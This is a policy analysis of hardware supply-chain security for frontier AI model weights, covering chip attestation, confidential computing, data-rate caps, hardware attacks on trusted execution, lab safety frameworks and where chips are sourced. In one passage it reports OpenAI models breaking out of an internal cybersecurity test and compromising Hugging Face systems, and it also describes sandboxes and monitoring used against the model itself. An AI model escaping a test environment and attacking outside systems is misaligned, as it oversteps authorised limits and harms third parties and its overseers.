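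A lab that designs its own chips can still approach the same manufacturers, since GlobalFoundries and Intel both take commercial orders. It could ask either company for custody records, restricted access to the production of its chips, and outside audits. It would have to negotiate and pay for these itself, and it couldn't grant security clearances to the manufacturer's staff. GlobalFoundries' older processes might be good enough for a management controller or an encryption chip, but an accelerator would need a process closer to Intel's 18A.

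The Pentagon has already involved commercial companies by paying NVIDIA and Microsoft to try Intel's process. A similar program for accelerators could give labs a trusted option without first making them military contractors. Labs could also use Nevo's government-owned facilities, where a federal agency would buy the hardware and could use the government's own programs. The lab would bring its model to a machine it didn't own.

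## The case for systems that need less trust in suppliers

Most labs can't use the Pentagon's accredited factories, so they will keep buying commercial hardware from companies they can't fully check. Some security engineers argue that because no buyer can vouch for every company that contributes to a rack, labs should design the data center so that one bad component can't leak the weights. Thiergart took roughly this position in the 2025 talk, and many of the technical controls in the draft SL5 standard apply it. The goal is to reduce the number of companies that could betray a lab from hundreds to a handful.

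### Proving which chip and firmware are running

The design starts with the accelerator's root of trust. The maker burns a secret key into the chip during manufacturing. When the chip starts up, each piece of firmware checks the maker's signature on the next piece before running it, and the chip records a fingerprint of what it loaded.

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) distinguishes this start-up check, which needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite, from attestation, which needs a private key that stays secret. Anyone who extracts the private key can forge the chip's attestations.

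Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced how attestation works on NVIDIA's H100 GPU:

1. The lab's checking software collects the GPU's certificates, confirms that they lead back to NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked.
2. The GPU sends a report with 64 records, which include fingerprints of its firmware and settings. It signs the report with a key derived from both its burned-in secret and its firmware.
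3. The software checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of correct values from NVIDIA. If any of them differ, it rejects the GPU.

The lab then no longer has to trust the board assembler, server builder or freight company not to load altered firmware onto the GPU or swap in a counterfeit. It still has to trust NVIDIA, which issues the chip's identity, signs its firmware and supplies the correct values. It also has to trust whoever handled the secret keys in the factory.

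Some boards carry a separate root-of-trust chip from another company, Microchip. Both that chip and the GPU's own permanent start-up code check the first piece of firmware, so a compromised Microchip part alone shouldn't be able to get altered firmware accepted.

Staff at an SL5 lab would also have to carry in copies of the correct values and the revocation lists, and keep them current, because a GPU on an isolated network can't reach NVIDIA's online services.

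Attestation also doesn't prove where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a common way of combining attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker can show the sender a genuine server's attestation while diverting the data to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

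### Memory the host can't read

Even if the GPU is genuine, the server around it might read the weights on their way in. To prevent this, NVIDIA has the host processor set up a confidential virtual machine, an isolated area whose memory the processor keeps encrypted. Software in that area sets up secret keys with the GPU, encrypts the weights and places them in ordinary memory, where the rest of the server can read them only in encrypted form. The GPU fetches the data, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. A firewall in the GPU stops the host from reading that region, and the GPU encrypts any results before sending them back.

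With this protection, the lab doesn't have to trust the server maker or a cloud company to keep the weights secret. It may not have to trust the author of the management controller's firmware either. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU blocks every path from that controller to customer data and lets it see only basic health readings. A firmware company's refusal to accept a lab's screening clause would then add much less risk of theft, although its firmware could still switch the server off.

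The lab still has to trust the makers of both the GPU and the host processor, and outsiders can examine only part of what they do. Gu and colleagues tested the H100's firewall by reading its control registers from the host. Turning the protection on cut the share of fields that returned values from 7.94 percent to 0.02 percent, but that still left 1,042 fields whose purpose NVIDIA hasn't documented.

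The researchers also found that the GPU and host exchange some information about commands unencrypted, which a compromised host could use to reorder or repeat commands. The confirmed leaks exposed details such as the timing and status of commands, not the model weights. But the researchers couldn't assess the path that carries ordinary GPU computing, because NVIDIA keeps that software closed-source.

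Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control its memory without relying on the host. The accelerator would cut off the host's access to that memory before decrypting anything and restore it only after encrypting the results. Even then, a compromised host might combine several approved operations into a sequence that copies out the weights.

The draft suggests two ways to prevent that. The accelerator's firmware could accept only approved sequences of operations, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, which also removes the need to trust the host processor. Or the lab could merge many operations into larger programs and verify that none of these programs can leak data. The second option doesn't need the chip company's help, but it makes the lab's software more complicated. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether either option is feasible for normal training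 and research.

### Encrypted links between chips

A frontier model is too large for one accelerator, so many accelerators each hold part of it and constantly exchange data. Under the draft, they prove their identities to each other without relying on the host, then encrypt everything they send, so a tampered cable or switch between them handles only encrypted data.

If the accelerators encrypt the data they send each other, the lab doesn't have to trust the companies that make the connecting parts to keep it secret. The lab still has to trust the accelerators, which usually come from one company, so a flaw in that company's encryption could expose every link. Encryption also can't stop a bad switch from dropping or delaying messages.

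### Two encryptors from different makers

The draft requires traffic between buildings to pass through two encryption devices. The inner device encrypts the data, and the outer device encrypts the result. Two matching devices at the other end reverse the process. If the outer device's maker has built in a backdoor, the device can leak only data that the inner one has already encrypted. If the inner device has the backdoor instead, a spy tapping the cable still sees only data encrypted by the outer one.

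If two manufacturers each have a 10 percent chance of being compromised, and the risks are independent, there is a 1 percent chance that both are compromised. But the risks may not be independent, because two manufacturers can buy the same chip or use the same encryption software. The draft requires different companies to produce the devices but doesn't require different parts inside them, so a lab would have to check for shared parts itself.

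Only this mechanism lets the lab avoid relying on any single company, at least for keeping the data on that link secret. Thiergart and colleagues still aren't sure it is enough to protect against a state over long distances. The draft prohibits direct network links between the Weight Enclaves, the isolated areas where machines can access the weights. Staff have to use encrypted disks to move anything between sites that is too large for the cap on outgoing data.

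### The cap on outgoing data

Each Weight Enclave sits inside a larger research network that has no outside connections. Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave, regardless of the software on either side. A thief would have to get the weights past this limit and then find a way out of the larger network.

The draft leaves labs to set the limit. The table below assumes a model with two trillion weights of one byte each, or two terabytes in total, and a thief who uses all the available capacity. The last column assumes four bytes per token of text.

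| Outgoing limit | Time to send a full copy | Text the enclave could send instead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second (no real cap) | 27 minutes | About 310 million tokens per second |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | About 31,000 tokens per second |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years | About 3,100 tokens per second |
| 25 kilobits per second | 20 years | About 780 tokens per second |

The bottom row is close to RAND's suggestion of limiting a year's output to 5 percent of the weights' size. A limit of one megabit per second looks too loose by itself, because an OC5 operation can last several years, and halving the precision of the stolen weights would cut the time needed to extract them to about three months.

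Monitoring can force a thief to go much more slowly, though. Using the entire limit would crowd out the lab's own traffic, and somebody would probably notice. With a limit of one megabit per second, a thief who took only 1 percent of the capacity to stay hidden would need about 50 years.

The cap also burdens researchers. At 25 kilobits per second, 1,000 AI agents working outside the enclave would each get less than one token per second from the model inside it. The draft suggests removing the model's reasoning before sending its answers, or sending only summaries and high-level plans. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the approach works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the lab needs.

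Like RAND's version, the cap works no matter who made the GPU, as long as the lab can trust the device that enforces it. But it barely protects small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key would take about a hundredth of a second to send at the lowest rate in the table. A thief who also stole one of the encrypted disks that staff carry between sites could use the key to read it. The accelerator therefore has to keep its keys where the host can't read them, and the lab needs to guard the disks as carefully as the enclave.

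### How far current products go

NVIDIA's products have some of these features. On its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, a confidential virtual machine can use one GPU or eight, but traffic among the eight is unencrypted. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encrypted links among up to eight GPUs in the next generation, Blackwell. In release notes published the same month, NVIDIA (2025) lists confidential computing on Blackwell only for single GPUs, so the company seems to have described the larger setup before fully supporting it.

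Thiergart and colleagues found that Blackwell falls short of the draft because its memory isolation and code checks depend on the host processor. NVIDIA's paper confirms that customers need an Intel or AMD processor with confidential computing. The draft's statement that commercial products exclude physical attacks from the threats they cover is too broad for NVIDIA, which excludes only sophisticated ones. NVIDIA counts "basic" physical attacks as in scope, including devices inserted between the processor and its memory.

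NVIDIA's current rack, Vera Rubin, extends the protected area across the whole rack. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* quotes an NVIDIA representative who credited this to the confidential computing feature of the Vera host processor. Vera Rubin therefore still depends on its host processor, but NVIDIA now makes that processor too. A lab no longer has to trust Intel or AMD, but it becomes more dependent on NVIDIA.

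Reduced performance may not be a serious obstacle to this part of the design. NVIDIA reports that confidential computing slows Blackwell only minimally, based on its own tests with the Qwen 3.5 model. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure and SpaceXAI among the cloud providers adopting it.

### Attacks on the host processor's protection

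Researchers have repeatedly broken the host protections that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell systems rely on. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail, an attack that uses an interposer, a small device placed between a processor and its memory, to record encrypted data from which the attacker can work out secrets. The researchers, quoted by SecurityWeek, said the attack also breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation, because the attestation relies on the host's confidential virtual machines.

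*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an interposer with about $159 worth of parts that can stop new data from reaching memory, so that the processor reads the old data as if it were current. Intel's and AMD's memory encryption hides the data but doesn't prove that it is the latest version. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that the designs omit that guarantee to cover the large memory of a cloud server. On Intel's system, the researchers made a virtual machine under their own control pass attestation as a trusted one.

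The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues name supply-chain tampering as one way to get physical access, for example by planting the device while the server is in transit. Confidential computing is supposed to protect the lab against such tampering. An SL5 facility would still make the attack harder, because its network is isolated and staff might find the device when they inspect the delivery.

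Another attack from the same month needs no physical access. *Mior* (2026) shows that malicious software on an AMD host can read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory, or forge its attestation.

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the scope of its product. Intel kept its earlier position in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are out of scope.

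Two months before TEE.fail, NVIDIA's paper stated the goal that interposers on the memory connection "cannot leak data or code". But NVIDIA relies on Intel and AMD to protect the host's memory, and they don't promise to stop interposers. A lab that had read only NVIDIA's paper could easily think it was protected from them.

These results strengthen the draft's case for keeping the weights encrypted until they reach the accelerator, and for attesting the accelerator without relying on the host. They don't mean that an interposer could read weights inside the GPU, whose memory is sealed in the same package as its processor. Gu and colleagues think that opening the package to probe it would probably destroy the chip. The published attacks were on Intel and AMD servers, so they don't show whether NVIDIA's Vera processor has the same weakness.

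### The companies that stay trusted

Critics can object that under this approach the lab still has to trust the most important suppliers, namely the company that designed the accelerator and the factories that fabricated and packaged it. The accelerator holds the weights in readable form, and supporters of restricting suppliers point out that an altered one can pass attestation. Ruiloba Portilla lists untrusted suppliers among the severe problems for security features built into chips, and adds that nobody can patch a hardware flaw after manufacturing.

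Supporters can answer that such systems at least reduce the number of companies a lab has to worry about. If that number falls from several hundred to five, the lab can examine each one much more closely. The Pentagon's clearances and audits would also be easier to apply to a few chip companies than to every firm that makes a cable or assembles a server. On this view, restricting suppliers and designing for less trust work well together.

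Another answer is to open the most sensitive part of the chip to inspection. OpenTitan, which Google and several partners launched in 2019, is an open-source design for a root of trust. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA began a similar project called Caliptra in 2022, for use inside larger chips such as processors and accelerators. Anyone can check these designs for backdoors, so the lab doesn't have to trust the designer of that part. But the factory could still alter the circuit, and the root of trust is only a tiny part of an accelerator. The rest of the design, including the circuits that handle the readable weights, can remain secret.

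Independent review can also reduce how much customers need to trust a vendor's firmware. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-center hardware, runs a program called S.A.F.E. in which approved security firms examine a vendor's firmware. They publish a short report that includes a fingerprint of the version they reviewed. The vendor can keep its source code private, and its customers can share one review instead of each demanding their own.

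Such a review is more useful when combined with attestation. If the fingerprint in the chip's signed report matches the one in the review, the lab has evidence that the chip is running the code the reviewers examined. This would largely solve a problem with RAND's SL4 audit, which doesn't show whether a delivered part runs the audited code. But the lab would still depend on the reviewers' skill and on the chip reporting its firmware accurately, and updates would be as burdensome as they are for RAND's audit.

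### What to do about sabotage

The other mechanisms are no better than the cap at preventing sabotage by the accelerator. If a sabotaged chip miscalculates, the encrypted links will deliver the wrong answer intact. NVIDIA's threat model for confidential computing also excludes denial of service, so the feature isn't meant to keep a machine running.

Labs could check some of the work instead. Ruiloba Portilla describes re-running random parts of a training run on trusted chips to verify what an AI developer has done, and a lab could use the same method to look for sabotage. If an implant corrupted 1 percent of the segments of a training run, a lab that re-ran 300 random segments would have a 95 percent chance of re-running at least one corrupted segment. If the implant corrupted one segment in 10,000, the chance would fall to 3 percent.

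To check the accelerators' results by re-running the work, the lab would need a smaller second set, preferably from a different designer and factory. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so a subtle error could pass for normal variation. Re-running the work also wouldn't prevent an implant from shutting the machines down on a certain date. To carry on after a shutdown, the lab would need enough working accelerators from another supplier, so it would still have to find a second source.

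## The case that frontier labs will not accept the cost and delay

Restricting suppliers and designing for less trust both require a frontier lab to spend money and wait for hardware. Some security people expect the labs to refuse. In an online discussion of whether SL5 could protect a model's weights for two years, one former practitioner wrote about requirements such as network isolation and supply-chain checks: "I'm not saying those things aren't needed. I'm saying you won't get them."

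The practitioner had often told organizations what a given level of assurance would take, and they had said they wouldn't do it. Usually they then adopted something much weaker and called it equivalent. The practitioner suspected that this had already begun at SL5, where RAND allows a few external connections to a network it calls completely isolated. This is one person's experience from outside the AI industry, but frontier labs have similar reasons to adopt weaker measures.

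### Why a lab might refuse

If a lab waits a year for vetted accelerators while its rivals use ordinary ones, the rivals can spend that year training better models. Even Thiergart, who wants labs to be able to reach SL5, thinks they have to keep a competitive pace. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart ruled out several government practices for this reason, arguing that US clearances take too long, extreme compartmentalization would reduce productivity too much, and leading engineers don't want to move to a data center in the desert.

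The lab also pays the whole cost of its security while others share the benefit, as Nevo argues. Some invented figures, in millions of dollars, show how the two problems combine. Vetted hardware spares the lab an expected loss of 30 and spares everyone else 100. It costs an extra 20, and a lab that buys it alone loses another 40 to its rivals. That lab would lose 60 to gain 30, so it refuses. If every lab buys the hardware, none loses ground to its rivals and each comes out 10 ahead. But if the hardware costs an extra 50 instead of 20, each lab would rather not buy it even if its rivals did, although the purchase is worthwhile for society.

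A thief can also choose the least protected of several labs with similar models. If five such labs each have an independent 50 percent chance of losing their model, the chance that at least one model leaks is 97 percent. If one lab cuts its risk to 5 percent, that chance falls only to 94 percent, but if all five do so, it falls to 23 percent.

The argument is weaker for sabotage, because much of the harm falls on the lab itself. Hardware that resists sabotage could help a lab compete, but its executives would have to pay for protection against a kind of attack that has no publicly known example.

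### What the labs have promised

The three best-known frontier labs all publish safety frameworks. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which reached version 3.3 in May 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1.

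| Lab | Attackers named | Use of RAND's levels | Hardware suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminals, corporate spies, untargeted state campaigns and, since version 3.0, insiders | Recommends SL4 for the industry | Its 2024 plans cover employees' devices |
| OpenAI | Insiders, but no grade of outside attacker | None | No specific rule |
| Google DeepMind | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups at its basic level | Adopts the goals of SL2 to SL4, but not RAND's list of measures | No specific rule |

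Google DeepMind's approach comes closest to RAND's, but it leaves out RAND's list of measures, which contains all of RAND's rules on hardware providers. A DeepMind model could therefore meet the framework's version of SL4 without the hardware audit that RAND requires at that level. DeepMind acknowledges this and quotes RAND's caution that the list is not a complete standard.

DeepMind's framework recommends "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra measures, for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks. DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want such models, but thinks anything stricter would probably hold back innovation more than is justified. It recommends SL4 only for a model that can fully automate the work of any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities, and stresses that the whole field has to adopt it. The framework doesn't recommend SL5 for any model.

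One of DeepMind's exceptions fits the skeptics' prediction well because it lets the company judge its security adequate if it matches or exceeds that of similar models elsewhere. If every lab used this exception, each could cite the others' security to justify its own, and none would have to make improvements first. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, credits the April 2026 revision with raising the security standard for misuse risks but criticizes its reliance on internal judgment.

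Anthropic has narrowed its security promises at least once. Its ASL-3 security standard, introduced for more dangerous models, already excluded state programs that specifically targeted the company. It also excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and in May 2025 Anthropic widened that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. After that change, the standard would not have required protection against a technician bribed by a foreign government to fit a device inside a server.

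Version 3.0, from February 2026, seems to have reversed part of that change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the company must now protect against insiders and that it recommends SL4 to the industry. But version 3.0 also separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks all labs should do. The company doubted that it could meet the highest requirements by itself, and cited RAND's view that stopping the strongest state attackers would take help from the national security community. The change log lists no further security changes up to version 3.3.

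Anthropic's non-binding plans from October 2024 called for buying employees' computers directly from vetted manufacturers and keeping a list of approved accessories. These measures resemble RAND's SL3 rule but don't cover the servers that hold the weights.

OpenAI says it encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, requires several people to approve access, and inspects the sites that host the weights. None of these measures protects against a tampered accelerator, because accelerators need the weights in unencrypted form. OpenAI also follows ISO 27001, a general security standard with some controls on suppliers, so it presumably reviews at least some of its vendors.

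OpenAI's other main policy is the Preparedness Framework, which it last replaced in April 2025. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that a clause lets the company adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, points out that OpenAI hadn't yet specified its response to models with "Critical" capabilities, the highest category. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching those thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the new version by early December.

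Some labs control more of their hardware than these documents suggest. Google designs its own accelerators, and its servers use a Google security chip called Titan as a root of trust. DeepMind's framework relies on Google's common security infrastructure, which presumably includes Titan. OpenAI is designing an accelerator with the chip company Broadcom, but presented the project mainly as a way to improve performance. A lab that designs chips for speed or cost can add security features at the same time, without having to justify the entire program on security grounds.

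No lab has publicly committed to the purchasing rules in the draft SL5 standard. The strongest sign of interest from the labs is the list of people whom Thiergart and colleagues credit in the draft. Besides the two senior security officials mentioned earlier, it includes three more people at Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. But being credited doesn't mean they endorse the draft, and security staff can help write a standard without having the authority to delay a training run.

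### The delays labs have already accepted

Labs do sometimes slow down for security. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it paused some of its training for two weeks and still had its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It writes that the new security standards for its research systems brought "great cost and delays".

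OpenAI also accepted the continuing expense of monitoring, which uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the model use it monitors, though the figure varies widely. A lab willing to pay for that might also pay 20 percent more for vetted accelerators. The price of trusted hardware may therefore be a smaller obstacle than the delay.

At the end of November, Anthropic announced a longer delay, postponing the training of its latest model by at least six weeks (Associated Press, *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

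These delays disprove the skeptics' strongest claim, that labs will never give up time for security. But they are poor evidence that labs would wait for hardware. A company can end a pause in training whenever it likes, while a wait for new accelerators could last years and depends on a supplier. OpenAI also acted after an incident it could see. A well-made implant might never cause a visible incident, and a lab that waited for proof would order replacements years too late.

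Much of the new work also concerns a different attacker, the AI model itself. OpenAI defines its security measures as limits on what AI systems can access or affect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists model weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by its own models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) does list stronger encryption of weights among the controls for OpenAI's Astra model, which should also help against an outside thief. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, focuses on alignment, sandboxes (isolated environments for running a model), blocking harmful actions, and monitoring. A sandbox can contain a model that misbehaves, but it runs on the same accelerators and network cards that a foreign state might have altered.

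### Having the government pay

One reply to the skeptics is that the government could buy the hardware, as it would for Nevo's proposed facilities. That would remove most of the direct cost and give suppliers a customer whose orders don't depend on one lab's budget. But the delay would remain, so a lab that moves its research into a government building two years from now may still fall behind a rival that uses commercial machines today. The lab would also have to accept the government's rules about who may enter.

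Thiergart suggests rewarding labs instead, for example with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations once they reach a certain security level. This could better answer the argument about rivals, because the secure lab gains something its rivals lack. If power limits a lab's growth, getting it earlier could make up for some of the time lost on hardware. But the reward has to be large enough, and somebody has to check the lab's security level before granting the reward. Otherwise, the lab could collect it for the kind of weak substitute the practitioner described.

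### Protecting a small site first

A lab could also apply the strictest sourcing requirements only to a small site. The draft SL5 design is similar in that it keeps research experiments run by AI models outside its Weight Enclaves, on the wider isolated network.

Suppose a lab with 500,000 accelerators sets aside 10,000 for a high-security site, and vetted hardware costs 30 percent more. Equipping the site would raise the lab's hardware bill by 0.6 percent, compared with 30 percent for replacing the whole fleet. Inspecting one accelerator in ten would mean examining 1,000 instead of 50,000. Most of the fleet could keep working while the lab waits for the vetted hardware, so its rivals would gain much less from the delay.

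However, the site protects only models that stay inside it. If the lab also runs the same model for customers in ordinary data centers, a thief will target those instead. Training is a harder problem because Thiergart and colleagues require it to take place inside an enclave, and each enclave has to fit in a single facility. The largest training runs may need most of a lab's accelerators, so the protected site would no longer be small. Training the model on ordinary machines and moving it to the site afterwards would leave it open to theft and sabotage throughout the run.

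A small site therefore suits a finished model that the lab uses only internally, which is close to the case the SL5 draft is meant for. But the site needs more accelerators as the model does more of the lab's research. Starting small is still a good way to find out which suppliers will cooperate and what vetting costs, and a lab could afford to do it alone.

### Binding every lab to the same rule

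A rule that binds all labs is the best answer to the argument about rivals. In the earlier example, it removes the loss of 40 that made each lab refuse, and it also keeps a thief from moving on to a less protected lab. DeepMind says its recommended security levels will be effective only if the whole field applies them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for AI legislation alongside voluntary steps by Anthropic. The labs give up little by making these statements before a legislature writes a bill, and a general duty to secure systems might never apply to the companies that make the hardware.

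An American rule wouldn't bind labs in other countries, which is a real weakness. But theft may be a foreign rival's cheapest way to catch up. If vetted hardware prevents that theft, the delay may disadvantage American labs less than it seems.

A binding rule alone also wouldn't prevent weak substitutes. It needs a definite test and someone outside the lab to apply it, and neither RAND's levels nor the SL5 draft provides both.

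The most workable version would probably be a law that requires strict sourcing at any site holding a model above a set capability, starting with small sites that hold finished models for labs' internal use. Each lab would face the same requirement as its domestic rivals and would need far fewer vetted machines. The law would have to cover large training runs later, because if it covered them before suppliers could deliver enough hardware, legislators would have to choose between halting training and granting exemptions, and the labs would press hard for exemptions.

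## How much trusted hardware could be made, and how soon

How soon a law could cover large training runs depends on how much hardware would qualify as trusted, which depends on how legislators define the term. Nearly all of the world's AI accelerators would qualify under a rule that barred only chipmakers from China and other adversaries, but none would currently qualify if the hardware had to be made entirely in the United States. A rule limited to allied countries could allow nearly all accelerators or almost none, depending on whether Taiwan counts as an ally.

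### Where the main parts come from

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the logic chips, the parts that do the calculations, for most leading accelerators, including designs from NVIDIA, AMD and Google. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the US think tank CNAS, puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chips at roughly 90 percent. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that over 90 percent of TSMC's total capacity is in Taiwan. TSMC also makes many of the host processors and network chips in AI servers, so a lab that found another source of GPUs would still depend on Taiwan for much of each server.

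Three companies supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds data to the logic chip. SK Hynix and Samsung make theirs mainly in South Korea, and Micron, an American company, makes most of its HBM in Asia. Four US chip designers took nearly all of the world's supply in the second half of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, and SK Hynix's chief executive has said it could continue until 2030.

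TSMC also does most of the packaging that joins the memory to the logic chip. Its main method, CoWoS, places both on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* treats TSMC as essentially controlling the world's CoWoS capacity.

Sources disagree about which input is scarcest. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 suggest it was memory, while CNAS lists finished logic wafers among the tightest constraints of 2026. On TSMC's Q2 2026 earnings call in July, chief executive C. C. Wei said packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". An accelerator needs all three, so a sourcing rule that reduced the supply of any one of them would probably cut production.

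Much less is public about the rest of the server. There seems to be no public breakdown of the world's server boards or data-center network equipment by country of manufacture. Even IAPS, which wants to move Chinese-made components out of the supply chain, doesn't estimate how many there are.

Trade figures give a clearer view of final assembly. Channel Insider's *Taiwanese Server Makers Turn Mexico Into a Major US AI Hub* (2026) reports that Mexico exported $46.9 billion of servers to the United States in the first five months of 2026, just behind Taiwan. Together, the two countries exported more than $90 billion, or about $225 billion a year at that pace. Taiwanese companies have paid for much of the growth in Mexico's server industry, so a server from Mexico may be made by a Taiwanese company and contain Taiwanese chips.

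| Part | Main sources | Production in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Logic chips | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | TSMC's first Arizona factory; Intel, with little outside business so far |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea; Micron, mostly in Asia | Apparently none in volume |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | Intel, using a different method; TSMC's plant is in early construction |
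| Boards | Several Asian countries, including China; no reliable shares | Some, but no reliable share |
| Network equipment | Chips largely from TSMC; no reliable shares for finished equipment | Some, but no reliable share |
| Final assembly | Taiwan and Mexico, for servers the United States imports | Some, but no reliable share |

### No supplier from an adversary country

The loosest definition excludes only companies from adversary countries. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* reports that five designers shipped a total of about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one NVIDIA H100 GPU. NVIDIA had 65.5 percent of the total, and Google was second. Huawei, the only one of the five from an adversary country, had about 3 percent.

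A ban on adversaries' accelerators would therefore leave about 97 percent of this output available. American labs would barely be affected, since they don't rely on Huawei. The companies that make the logic, memory and packaging for the other four designers would also qualify if the rule is based on where a company has its headquarters.

The result could be very different if the rule covers every part in the server. A single Chinese connector or power component would then disqualify a server even if all its chips were acceptable, and nobody has published enough data to show how many current servers would qualify. A rule based on where parts are made, rather than on the manufacturer's nationality, would exclude still more servers. Samsung and SK Hynix both have factories in China that make conventional memory chips, which can end up in a server's ordinary memory or storage.

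Under that strict reading, cheap parts would run short before accelerators did. They are also the easiest to replace, because a new production line for cables or connectors costs far less than a chip factory and is quicker to build. A lab could reasonably phase in the rule, applying it at once to chips and boards that can access the weights and giving suppliers a few years for the rest.

### Allied countries only

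An allied-only rule needs a list of allies, and Taiwan, the most important supplier, is the hardest to classify. The United States does not recognize Taiwan as a country, but Fortune (2025) describes it as Taiwan's strongest backer and biggest arms provider. A list based on defense treaties would exclude Taiwan, but one based on technology cooperation would almost certainly include it.

If Taiwan is on the list, the rule leaves the same 97 percent as a ban on adversaries' chips. Memory would probably be the first constraint, as it already was in 2025 without any rule. Mexico complicates the list because it is a close trading partner of the United States but not a treaty ally. Leaving it out would exclude one of the two largest sources of imported servers, so finished racks could run short even while accelerators were available. Manufacturers could move assembly elsewhere, and how quickly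 they expanded in Mexico suggests this would take much less time than moving chip production.

If the requirements excluded Taiwan, almost no current accelerator would qualify. The first shortage would be in packaging. TSMC's Arizona factory makes some logic chips, but TrendForce, a market research firm, reported in June 2026 that many of them still have to be sent to Asia for advanced packaging. Shipping them there and back adds two ocean crossings, and each is another chance for tampering.

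Samsung is the most plausible substitute because it makes logic and HBM in South Korea and also offers packaging. But chip designers can't send Samsung the files they prepared for TSMC, since each manufacturer's process has its own design rules. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that learning a new technology, testing it and preparing capacity takes about five years. He has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but even if the switch took half that time, a designer that started in early 2027 would not reach large-scale production until after the middle of 2029.

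### Made entirely in the United States

No leading accelerator meets this definition today, because its memory comes from abroad. Packaging is a lesser obstacle, since Intel already packages chips in New Mexico and its EMIB-T method competes with CoWoS. Wei said the technology looked good and welcomed any relief for TSMC's own packaging lines. A designer would have to adapt its accelerator to Intel's method, and the accelerator still wouldn't meet the definition until someone made HBM in the United States.

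The definition also has to limit what "entirely" covers. TSMC's Arizona factory prints circuit patterns with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and its wafers and chemicals have their own supply chains. If the definition included tools and materials, no advanced chip factory could meet it. A workable version would have to cover only the parts that end up in the server.

Legislators who want more American production could choose a looser rule that requires only American-made logic chips and accepts memory and packaging from allies, including Taiwan. This is one possible reading of the White House's phrase "American products". NVIDIA could already supply some accelerators under it. NVIDIA's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence* reports that in October 2025 the company celebrated the first Blackwell wafer from TSMC's Arizona factory, and that the chip had reached volume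 production there.

Under the looser rule, a lab that insisted on American-made logic chips would be about one generation behind its rivals until at least late 2027. TSMC's operating Arizona factory uses a 4-nanometer process, which suits NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin systems and Google's latest chips need TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which isn't yet available in Arizona.

### American plants, operating and announced

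TSMC's plans for Arizona have grown to $265 billion and 12 factories and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), but only one of the 12 is making chips.

| TSMC plant in Arizona | Position in December 2026 | Public target |
|---|---|---|
| First factory, 4 nm | In volume production since late 2024 | Already met |
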